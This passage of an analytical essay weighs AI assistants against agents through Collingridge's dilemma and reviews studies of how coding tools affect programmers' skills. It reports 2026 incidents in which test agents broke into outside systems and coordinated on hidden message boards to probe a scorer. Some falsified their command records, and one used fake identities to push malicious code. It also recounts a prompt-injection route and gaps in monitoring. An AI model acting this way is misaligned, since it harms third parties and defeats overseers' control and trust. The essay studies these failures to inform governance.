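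He supports this by counting deaths. Three Mile Island, in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected death toll is zero. For Fukushima, in 2011, projected radiation deaths among the public also round to zero, although the evacuation killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people during or soon after the 1986 accident. A United Nations estimate projects about 4,000 early deaths from cancer among some five million people with lower exposures, down from an earlier estimate of 10,000. By comparison, pollution from American coal power caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone.

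These figures are good evidence that people can manage a danger they do not fully understand, but weaker evidence against Collingridge, who also objected that nuclear plants were huge, slow to build and expensive to abandon. A reactor can run safely for forty years and still be a mistake that is too expensive to correct. Parson does not count nuclear waste or the diversion of material to weapons as part of the success, and he concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge such rare events.

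His remaining possible successes concern scientific research that might have caused a catastrophe. In the early 1970s biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms, and some experts feared that a modified organism might escape and spread. Others thought this far-fetched, and no one could calculate the risk. Researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the risk, then continued under stricter laboratory rules. Control was strong because public agencies funded much of the work and could set conditions, and because the researchers formed a small, close network.

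A similar argument arose over whether new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Nobody needed a moratorium on the experiments, because engineers were still building the only two machines that could run them. When Parson wrote, the United States had also paused funding for experiments to make lethal flu viruses spread between mammals.

Nothing terrible followed from the DNA research or the colliders, but that proves little. Parson acknowledges that the assessments may have been more a ritual than a basis for judgement, and that humanity may have been lucky.

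### Risks that have proved difficult

The dilemma fits best when scientists discover that a widely used product may cause harm in a previously unknown way. In the 1970s Molina and Rowland found that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Such a discovery is uncertain at first, and scientists may sincerely disagree about it. Firms that sell the product have a reason to prolong the disagreement, and governments may lack the laws and institutions to respond. Parson concludes that the discovery of a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than the arrival of a new technology does. Governments did eventually control ozone depletion and most similar problems, though more slowly and with more conflict than in the familiar cases.

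Leaded petrol probably belongs here as well, since the discovery was that lead could do harm at levels that Kehoe considered natural.

By the time politicians took up climate change, by contrast, scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century and had confirmed two or three decades earlier that it could matter. Parson blames most of the later controversy on material and ideological interests. He also cites a 1993 article by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that people overfish because political pressure settles each uncertainty about the fish stock in favour of a bigger catch. In cases like these, control may fail even if *K* comes early enough, because people who gain from the activity get to interpret what is known.

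Smartphones pose a different difficulty because their effects on road safety, and on the social and sexual behaviour of adolescents, depend much less on the device than on how people respond to it. Even a simple improvement can prompt a response that reduces its benefit. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can undo up to a third of the saving. Parson expects such responses to matter most when a technology has many uses and offers a familiar temptation, such as a benefit now that brings harm later, or a private gain that harms everyone else. The effects then can't be known until people change their habits, by which time controlling the technology means regulating thousands of separate uses, where enforcement is difficult and may intrude on personal liberty.

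The last difficult type consists of technologies that hardly anyone can define. Parson's examples include artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and cloning. In each case, the public and politicians group various methods and aims under one name, and then argue about the name.

### Where assistants and agents fit

Sorting the possible harms of assistants and agents is more useful than sorting the systems themselves. Neither fits neatly into one type, because the same product can cause several harms that work in different ways.

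| Possible harm | Where it mostly arises | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The system deletes records or moves money without authority | Agents | Permissions, which security staff already know how to limit |
| A specially built web address makes the system leak files | Agents, and research tools that read the web | A route that researchers found only recently |
| A programmer uses a wrong fix without checking it | Assistants | How far the reader trusts the answer |
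| A person approves requests without reading them | Agents that ask first | How often the agent asks, and how people react |
| A company drops human review because its rivals have | Agents | Competition |
| Someone makes a bad decision after a persuasive answer | Assistants | How people respond to advice |

Unauthorised access is the harm most typical of agents, and people could understand it early to the extent that it resembles older problems. Dishonest employees, stolen passwords and faulty scripts were damaging companies long before language models existed, and companies have limited permissions and kept logs for just as long. A company can keep an agent out of the payroll system without a theory of machine intelligence.

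Unlike exhaust gas, an agent that meets a blocked route may try another. How often this happens has to be learned from incident records, but the possibility alone makes a list of known weaknesses less complete than a list of known pollutants. The web-address attack on the browser agent Comet was a new way to cause a known kind of harm. A company that had limited what Comet could access would have lost less, even without knowing about the attack.

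That is an argument for the kind of precaution used with nuclear power, and some of the conditions for it exist. The three companies whose models power most prominent agents could build safeguards into those models. But thousands of customers then connect the models to their own tools, and few of these customers resemble the operator of a power station. Too few people fear agents for strict control to be uncontroversial. Layers of safety also help most when they fail independently, and an agent and the program checking it may well make the same mistake if they run on the same model.

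Training the most capable models is more like the DNA research, since few organisations can do it and experts disagree about whether it could end in catastrophe. But the biologists depended heavily on public money, while private companies pay for most of the leading models and compete to sell them. A government could still impose a pause by law, but changing the terms of a grant would not be enough. If agents could cause a disaster on that scale, people would know very little about that risk, however much security staff know about permissions.

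Most harms from assistants, like those from smartphones, depend on how people respond to them. A wrong answer does no harm until someone believes it, and the effects on skill and judgement may take years to show as people come to rely on the assistant. Agents raise the same difficulty through the people who oversee them. Reviewers stop reading, and managers remove the reviewers because a competitor has done so. Gwern describes this pressure. It is also a fair example of the temptation Parson has in mind, since each company gains speed at once, while any harm may come later and fall on somebody else.

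An agent's wrong refunds appear on a bank statement, though perhaps too late to recover the money. People may take longer to find out about the harms assistants cause, so having a person decide each step doesn't necessarily make assistants the safer choice.

### One name for many systems

The name "artificial intelligence" makes this harder to sort out because it covers both chat assistants that suggest a few lines of code and agents that release the code at night. A survey on whether "AI" makes programmers careless will mix the two, and its average may not describe either. Critics can cite an accident with an agent as evidence against assistants, and companies can cite years of harmless chat as evidence for agents. In Parson's terms, the broad name makes it harder to see differences in how harm comes about and how serious it is, so people learn less from the same experience.

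Broad terms like "AI" also make control harder. A rule for all AI may burden spelling checkers without covering who can approve a payment. A narrower rule may be easy to avoid. Researchers got around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research by making small advances that the wording did not cover. The term "agent" is only a partial improvement. If a law applied to systems that act without approval, a company could avoid it by adding an approval button that users press without reading the request.

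Schmidt similarly complains that "synthetic biology" is a popular label whose exact meaning is unclear. He argues that labels attract hopes and fears and help decide whose research belongs to a field. The same is probably true of "agent", a label that helps a company attract customers but becomes a liability when it wants to avoid regulation. A rule based on what a system can do, such as spend money or delete records without a person's consent, would be harder to escape by renaming the product.

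### A tension that varies

The tension between learning about a technology and controlling it remains, but its strength varies from case to case, and often between two harms of the same product. A company setting up an agent today probably knows enough to limit what it can spend, and the limit is easy to set at the start. The dilemma applies almost in full to the effects of relying on an assistant for ten years. Those effects can hardly be known until many people have done so, and by then schools and employers may have arranged their work around assistants.

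Even when knowledge comes late, control may not be lost for good. Governments acted on ozone-depleting chemicals and lead after industries had grown up around both. Parson rejects the claim that adequate control is impossible, but he thinks the tension is real and widespread. He also expects the difficult types to become more common, partly because techniques such as AI have so many possible uses that more will depend on how people respond.

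Knowledge may not settle the matter even if it arrives in time. Writers on automated vehicles often assume that governing them responsibly requires more knowledge of their future effects. Schippl (2024), in *Technology assessment and the governance of automated vehicles*, asks whether the trouble is a Collingridge dilemma or a lack of normative orientation (roughly, a lack of agreed aims). The same question applies to the shop. Its owner and customers might know exactly how many wrong refunds an agent will send each year and still disagree about whether faster repairs are worth those errors.

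## What was predicted about agents acting out of bounds, and what happened

Nobody can yet tell the shop's owner how many wrong refunds an agent will send in a year. But people have long predicted a rarer and more serious failure, in which an agent acts out of bounds. This means it does something the people running it did not authorise, usually because that looks like a way to finish its task. In 2026, several agents being tested did this to organisations that had no part in the tests. These cases let us check how much people knew in advance, which is what the first half of Collingridge's dilemma is about.

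A prediction may correctly identify a kind of failure without indicating when it will happen, how often, or how bad it will be. Whether the prediction was about agents in particular also matters for the choice between assistants and agents, since a warning about all AI gives no reason to prefer one design.

### Predictions from 2008 to 2024

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still do harm. Omohundro described several "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have unless explicitly counteracted. Such a system would try to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. He predicted a kind of behaviour, but not when it would appear or how often. The prediction is also hard to refute, because when a system behaves well, its designers may have counteracted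 the drives.

The argument assumes systems that seek goals, so it fits agents better than assistants. But Omohundro did not expect other designs to last. He said in a talk on the paper that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on one architecture as it learned and improved itself. Waser, however, argued in the same year that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, which would make highly capable systems less of a threat.

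*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) was more precise about how things would go wrong. It defined an accident as a case in which a system designed for some objective does something harmful and unexpected. Two of its problems were side effects, where a system does damage on the way to its goal, and reward hacking, where it earns a high score in a way its designer did not intend. The running example was a cleaning robot, which acts on the world as an agent does, but the definition covered any system with an objective. Again, the paper did not predict when accidents would happen or how often.

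*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of these problems with real cases to find what the original scheme had left out. The scheme sorted accidents by where in the technical design process something went wrong, so it had no obvious place for accidents in which a team saw a warning and didn't pass it on.

Chan and colleagues were the first of these writers to single out agents clearly. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), they treated agency as something new systems were gaining by degrees, and argued that people should anticipate the harms instead of waiting for them. They also correctly noted strong economic and military incentives to build such systems. Their follow-up, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), separates agents from systems that "only aid human decision-making", a distinction close to the one between agents and assistants.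 One risk they considered specific to agents was that there would no longer be a human in the loop.

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in which Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues defined agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision, and said that these systems create risks of harm. They proposed seven practices, including limiting an agent's actions, keeping its reasoning legible, monitoring it automatically and being able to interrupt it. These are precautions more than forecasts, but people usually recommend a way to interrupt a system only if they think it might not stop by itself.

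### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from Redwood Research worked with METR's staff on the investigation.

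OpenAI had given the agents hacking problems from a test called ExploitGym. An agent passes by retrieving hidden data, known as the flag, from a program with a particular weakness. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) without open internet access, but left out many of the safeguards it puts on its public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and METR found that some were impossible.

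Stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages. According to METR, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. In the following days, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

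Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. A month later, METR concluded instead that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right flag for any problem, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI still says the search for solutions was a primary driver, though it agrees that many agents carried on for days after they had the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how the agents got the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

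Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and took no part. One agent paused because its task did not cover attacking a real company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

An internal team at OpenAI had already noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the package store outage in early July did not know about the board or what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the store and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's security alerts picked up unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

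OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning, a precaution Shavit and colleagues had recommended in 2023, but it was not running any on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### Tests at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations in six of them. The models were working on fictional hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that helped run the tests.

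In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the systems of a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it about an hour later. In the sixth, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

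The models responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped. Anthropic finds the pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but rightly warns that three incidents are not an experiment. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as people intend.

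That explanation works less well for the tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. They deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

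In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities, used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but its instructions didn't forbid deception either, because AISI had not thought such a rule clearly necessary for a model with alignment training.

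Some of AISI's task descriptions were faulty and led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. But the agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty descriptions can't fully explain its behaviour. AISI's analysis found mixed evidence about when, if ever, the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

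### Cases that came to light later

An OpenAI agent also got past the controls on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Nobody found patient records among them. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that the portal was one of four government websites OpenAI's agents had accessed, and that they had also written files inside the portal's system. OpenAI apologised to Australia in September.

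In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI companies had told it of similar cases. Aryan reported in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that agents under test had read personal data and confidential business records, using credentials that organisations had left exposed. None of those organisations had noticed. An unnamed official later told the Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). The official said the damage was relatively limited because the companies had found the activity themselves and reported it in time.

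On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a smaller case that may be more relevant to an office. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

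CERT-In also found criminals using agents to break into Indian companies for money. Those agents did what their operators wanted, so their attacks are evidence about misuse and should be counted separately. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent looking for its cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained such credentials at two other companies. This case is relevant to the predictions only if nobody sent the agent to steal credentials.

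### What the counts leave open

Two of the investigations give both the number of bad runs and the number of runs that staff examined.

| Test | Runs with action out of bounds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | Internet on, misuse filters off, some tasks faulty |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | The same |
| AISI, five other models | 0 of 44 | The same |
| Anthropic's review of Claude models | 6 of 141,006 | Usual safeguards off; in the six runs, internet open by mistake |

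The rates for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and for Claude models in Anthropic's review differ by a factor of almost 5,000, which is a good reason not to treat either as the rate for agents in general. Anthropic's rate is based on runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and most of its hacking tests are meant to have no connection. AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity, so the nine runs out of 43 may be closer to one bad event than to nine.

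Most agents at OpenAI did not take part either. METR reports that the company launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so the 1,200 on the message board were at most about 6 per cent of them. That share also depends on how many agents came across the board.

OpenAI provides the only comparison with normal conditions. After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. This is encouraging and supports the view that much of the choice between assistant and agent lies in the software around a model. But OpenAI gave no starting rate. If the model misbehaved in one run in five, a hundredfold fall would leave one in 500, or about two a day for a company that runs an agent a thousand times a day.

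No one has published a figure for how often agents act out of bounds in ordinary use. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but people may not have been looking. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, told ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that a firm without good monitoring could easily have agents doing things it doesn't want and never notice. Korman sells monitoring, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but none of the affected Indian organisations had noticed anything, and neither had the two that Anthropic managed to reach.

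The number of known cases depends heavily on how hard developers look. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). On the same day Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents, though these may turn out to be false alarms. METR (2026), however, found no evidence in an initial scan of its own evaluations that agents had hacked anyone.

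Developers also decide what to publish. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. Without the model and settings, outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether a product they use has the same fault.

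METR's investigation was the best outside check on any of these cases, but it had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the range of dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They had so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that they did some of their editing with a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on a forum copy of the report wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident. That standard seems reasonable, but nobody met it in 2026.

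### What the predictions got wrong

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome so the system can pick the best one. The agents of 2026 showed little sign of this. Their goals came from written instructions and shifted with whatever else they read. Some agents at OpenAI stopped working on their own problems and collected access and credentials for the group. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model in its runs pursued a goal of its own.

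But gathering access because it may be useful later is what Omohundro meant by a drive to acquire resources, and his conclusion has proved more accurate than his reasons for it.

Omohundro was less accurate in expecting almost all such systems to protect the measure of their own success from corruption, because a rational system would want real success. Many agents at OpenAI spent days trying to deceive the scorer. Omohundro could reply that the scorer was part of OpenAI's test and was never the agents' own measure. Even so, someone who had read about reward hacking in 2016 would have been better prepared for this behavior.

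Companies came to build most agents by taking a model trained on human text, teaching it to follow instructions in a chat, and then giving it tools. Neither the 2008 paper nor the 2016 one described this method. Chan and colleagues included language models with tools among their examples in January 2024, but the development had already begun by then, as ChatGPT had been public for over a year.

In 2016, a government that wanted to hold back agents might have restricted robots and game-playing programs and encouraged language models as the harmless alternative. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were developed from language models. A correct warning about agents could therefore have led to a rule that restricted the wrong systems, unless the rule applied to what a system could do, whatever its design.

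The early papers also concentrated on a system and its designer. Much of what failed in 2026 was communication between people. Two companies misunderstood each other about an internet connection, and a team's observation in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. These failures would have been familiar to engineers in other industries, but nobody could have predicted them from a theory of machine goals.

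### Allowing for hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Picking out old predictions that resemble the news makes it worse, since this leaves out the warnings about things that never happened. Using texts dated before the outcome helps, but it does not correct for that selection. People's actions before they knew the outcome are often better evidence, because they had to act on what they expected at the time.

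On that evidence, OpenAI expected some trouble. It put its agents in sandboxes and had built monitors to read their reasoning. But it restarted the tests without the monitors within days of an outage the agents had caused, which suggests that the people in charge did not expect anything like the attack. AISI's staff gave agents open internet access because they had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and they concede that they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. They had expected the agents to download tools, but not to target real people, and they describe the behaviour as reaching "an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

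In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had wrong when she began. She had pictured a few agents escaping separately, perhaps occasionally coming across one another's files, and going to Hugging Face to steal answers. She had not expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves on message boards, or individual agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. The last surprise was how far the agents went to falsify their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command while it ran another.

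Cotra knew the subject well and knew that an attack had taken place, but she still underestimated it. Her list was not strictly a failed forecast, because she was guessing from incomplete news about an event that had already happened. One commenter on her post was not surprised at all, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

Vivid incidents can also lead people to blame AI agents for failures the agents didn't cause. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, though he himself was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations pointed to ordinary faults,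 such as a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank.

### What people could have foreseen

Some people foresaw this kind of failure. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described a system that cheats its scorer and does damage in the process. OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour with that of a boat-racing program from about that time, which learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's own researchers had recommended limits on actions, automatic monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent. For precautions of that size, *K*, the date by which people know enough to justify a change, came at least two and a half years before the attack.

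It was also foreseeable that mainly agents would fail this way, since an assistant without tools can't break into anything. Korman draws a similar contrast between chatting with a system and leaving it alone for hours with a hard problem. The incidents support him, since the agents involved took many steps without approval and many were stuck. The evidence clearly favours assistants on this one harm.

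None of the early works said when agents would start acting out of bounds, and a reader in 2016 could have waited ten years for the prediction to matter. OpenAI could learn from theory what to look for, but it could find out when the problem had arrived only by monitoring its agents. Its team saw disallowed internet access about six weeks before the attack, which was long enough to act if the right people had understood it.

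Nobody predicted how often agents would act out of bounds, and nobody yet knows how often they do in ordinary use. A shop owner can learn that such incidents happen, and which precautions would have stopped several of them, but not whether to expect one next month or one in a hundred years. This gap matters most for a proposal to do without agents altogether, because people would want to compare what they would give up with an estimate of the harm avoided.

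Severity is the hardest to judge because the predictions varied so widely. Omohundro's argument sets no upper limit on the harm, while the people running the tests in 2026 expected much less than what happened. The damage so far has been modest: stolen credentials, some private data and a great deal of repair work. Several of the worst attempts failed because one person or an automatic check caught them.

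Two people close to the events have since made predictions with deadlines. Cotra wrote at the end of August 2026 that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and first author on the 2016 paper, predicted that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Both predictions concern what agents could do, so a 2027 without such incidents would not show that either was wrong.

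## What is known about effects on work, skills and beliefs

An agent that stays within bounds and does exactly what its user asked can still change what the user is able to do without it. If the shop's programmer lets an agent repair the double charges, the repair may be sound, but the programmer may be unable to explain the payment code to the next person who has to change it. Effects like this depend on how people respond to a system, and Parson thinks that dependence makes a risk hard to know early.

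To separate the effects of agents from those of assistants, researchers would have to give people the same task and the same model, randomly assign each person an assistant or an agent, and compare the results. Most studies compare AI with no AI, or treat all AI tools as one category. At least two trials have come closer to this design, both with students writing code.

### The same task with an assistant or an agent

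*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 20 students, recruited in the spring of 2025, who used GitHub Copilot every week and had never tried a coding agent. Each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself. The order was random. Some students fixed bugs or added features in real software projects, while others collected data from the web and analysed it.

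The students got 25 per cent of the tasks right with Copilot and 60 per cent with the agent. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of a student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. Including the time the agent worked alone, the total was 27.9 minutes, so the agent didn't make the work faster overall, but it left the student free for about half of that time. Just over half of the students said they understood Copilot's output better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three of the four authors worked for All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, though they did report that students often preferred to keep using Copilot.

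Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested understanding directly. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to program a variant of noughts and crosses. Half of the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files, while the others used a chatbot. Both ran on GPT-4.1. Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and then all of them added features to the game with only the chatbot to help.

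Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large gap by the usual convention. When adding features, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for their better starting code. Beginners who used the agent also handed in code as accurate as that of more experienced students, so a teacher or employer who saw only the finished game could not have told them apart.

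How students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter. The six who sometimes let edits through automatically averaged 62 per cent on the questions, while the seven who sometimes accepted edits file by file averaged 78 per cent. These groups were very small, and the careful reviewers knew more to begin with, but even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. The students noticed that they understood less with the agent ("I didn't have to think at all," one wrote) but still preferred it.

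The trial's main weakness is that its chatbot was much more restricted than an ordinary chat assistant, which would write the whole game if asked. Balepur and colleagues told the chatbot to refuse anything beyond help with syntax and to write no more than five lines at a time, and it could not see the student's code. The trial is therefore good evidence that people understand code better when they have to write it, but weaker evidence about the assistants that companies sell.

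### What people learn with a chat assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested an assistant without those restrictions, but compared it with having no AI. They asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and would produce a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

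The developers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for the others. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though headlines reported it as "17 per cent lower". The developers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that may have been chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, which test a skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes.

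This trial tested a chat assistant, not an agent. A programmer who copies whole answers from a chat window still formally decides every step, but may learn very little. Anthropic, where the research took place, broke down the results by how people used the assistant. Four developers who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, nearly as much as those without AI. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

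The two trials suggest that how much thinking people still do matters more than whether they use an assistant or an agent. An assistant lets people do that thinking but does not require it. However, neither trial compared an agent with an unrestricted chat assistant, which is the choice most programmers have.

A quiz taken minutes after a task is also weak evidence of skill a year later. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured people's unaided performance on logic puzzles before and after a period in which they could ask for simulated AI help. It reports that people asked more often when help cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. But people chose whether to ask, and those who were already struggling probably asked more.

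For longer periods, the only evidence is records of what people did. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce limits on AI, so the researchers looked for signs of AI use in people's practice records. Stronger signs went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had made the rosters of two elite contests. The researchers' explanation is that contests that ban AI let through people who use it alongside practice and keep out those who use it in place of practice. If they are right, a company that looks only at its best programmers will miss any harm AI does to the skills of the others.

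### More code than people can check

People may learn less from a piece of work and still get far more of it done. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study to separate kinds of tool, and uses records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It distinguishes autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches and approves; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return the finished change. The study matched each adopter of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

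Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 per cent. With interactive agents on top, the rise was about 140 per cent, and with autonomous agents about 180 per cent. The effect shrank at each stage between a line of code and a product that somebody can install:

| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
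| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and interactive agents by 20 per cent. If those effects multiply, the combined increase is 32 per cent, which accounts for the whole rise in releases. Autonomous agents seem to have added many commits but hardly any finished software, though they had been available for only about a year.

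Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with fresh effort, much of it human. Suppose the amount arriving grows by a factor *A* while the effort stays the same. Let *θ* be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the amount arriving rises by 1 per cent. The remaining quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can stand in for human effort. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. At that value, the stage's output grows by a factor of

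[*θA*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

If *θ* is one half, for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. The rest of the code has to wait for a person. This adds to the pressure Gwern described to drop the programmer's review.

The number of new apps rose in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

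These figures reflect more than the difference between assistants and agents. Autocomplete dates from 2022 and the agents from 2025, so part of the increase from 40 to 180 per cent is due to better models. Demirer and colleagues left out chatbots, the most familiar kind of assistant, and they say the line between interactive and autonomous agents is blurring because the same product can work either way. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that the few studies of people working with coding agents contradict one another, and in one 2025 trial experienced developers were 19 per cent slower with AI.

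*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. Much of that rise happened across the company, regardless of who was using AI. The study's preferred estimate, which compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, was 1.46 times. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level.

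The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper bound for other firms. They also counted using either Cursor or Claude Code as adopting AI, so their study cannot show whether assistants or agents produced the gain.

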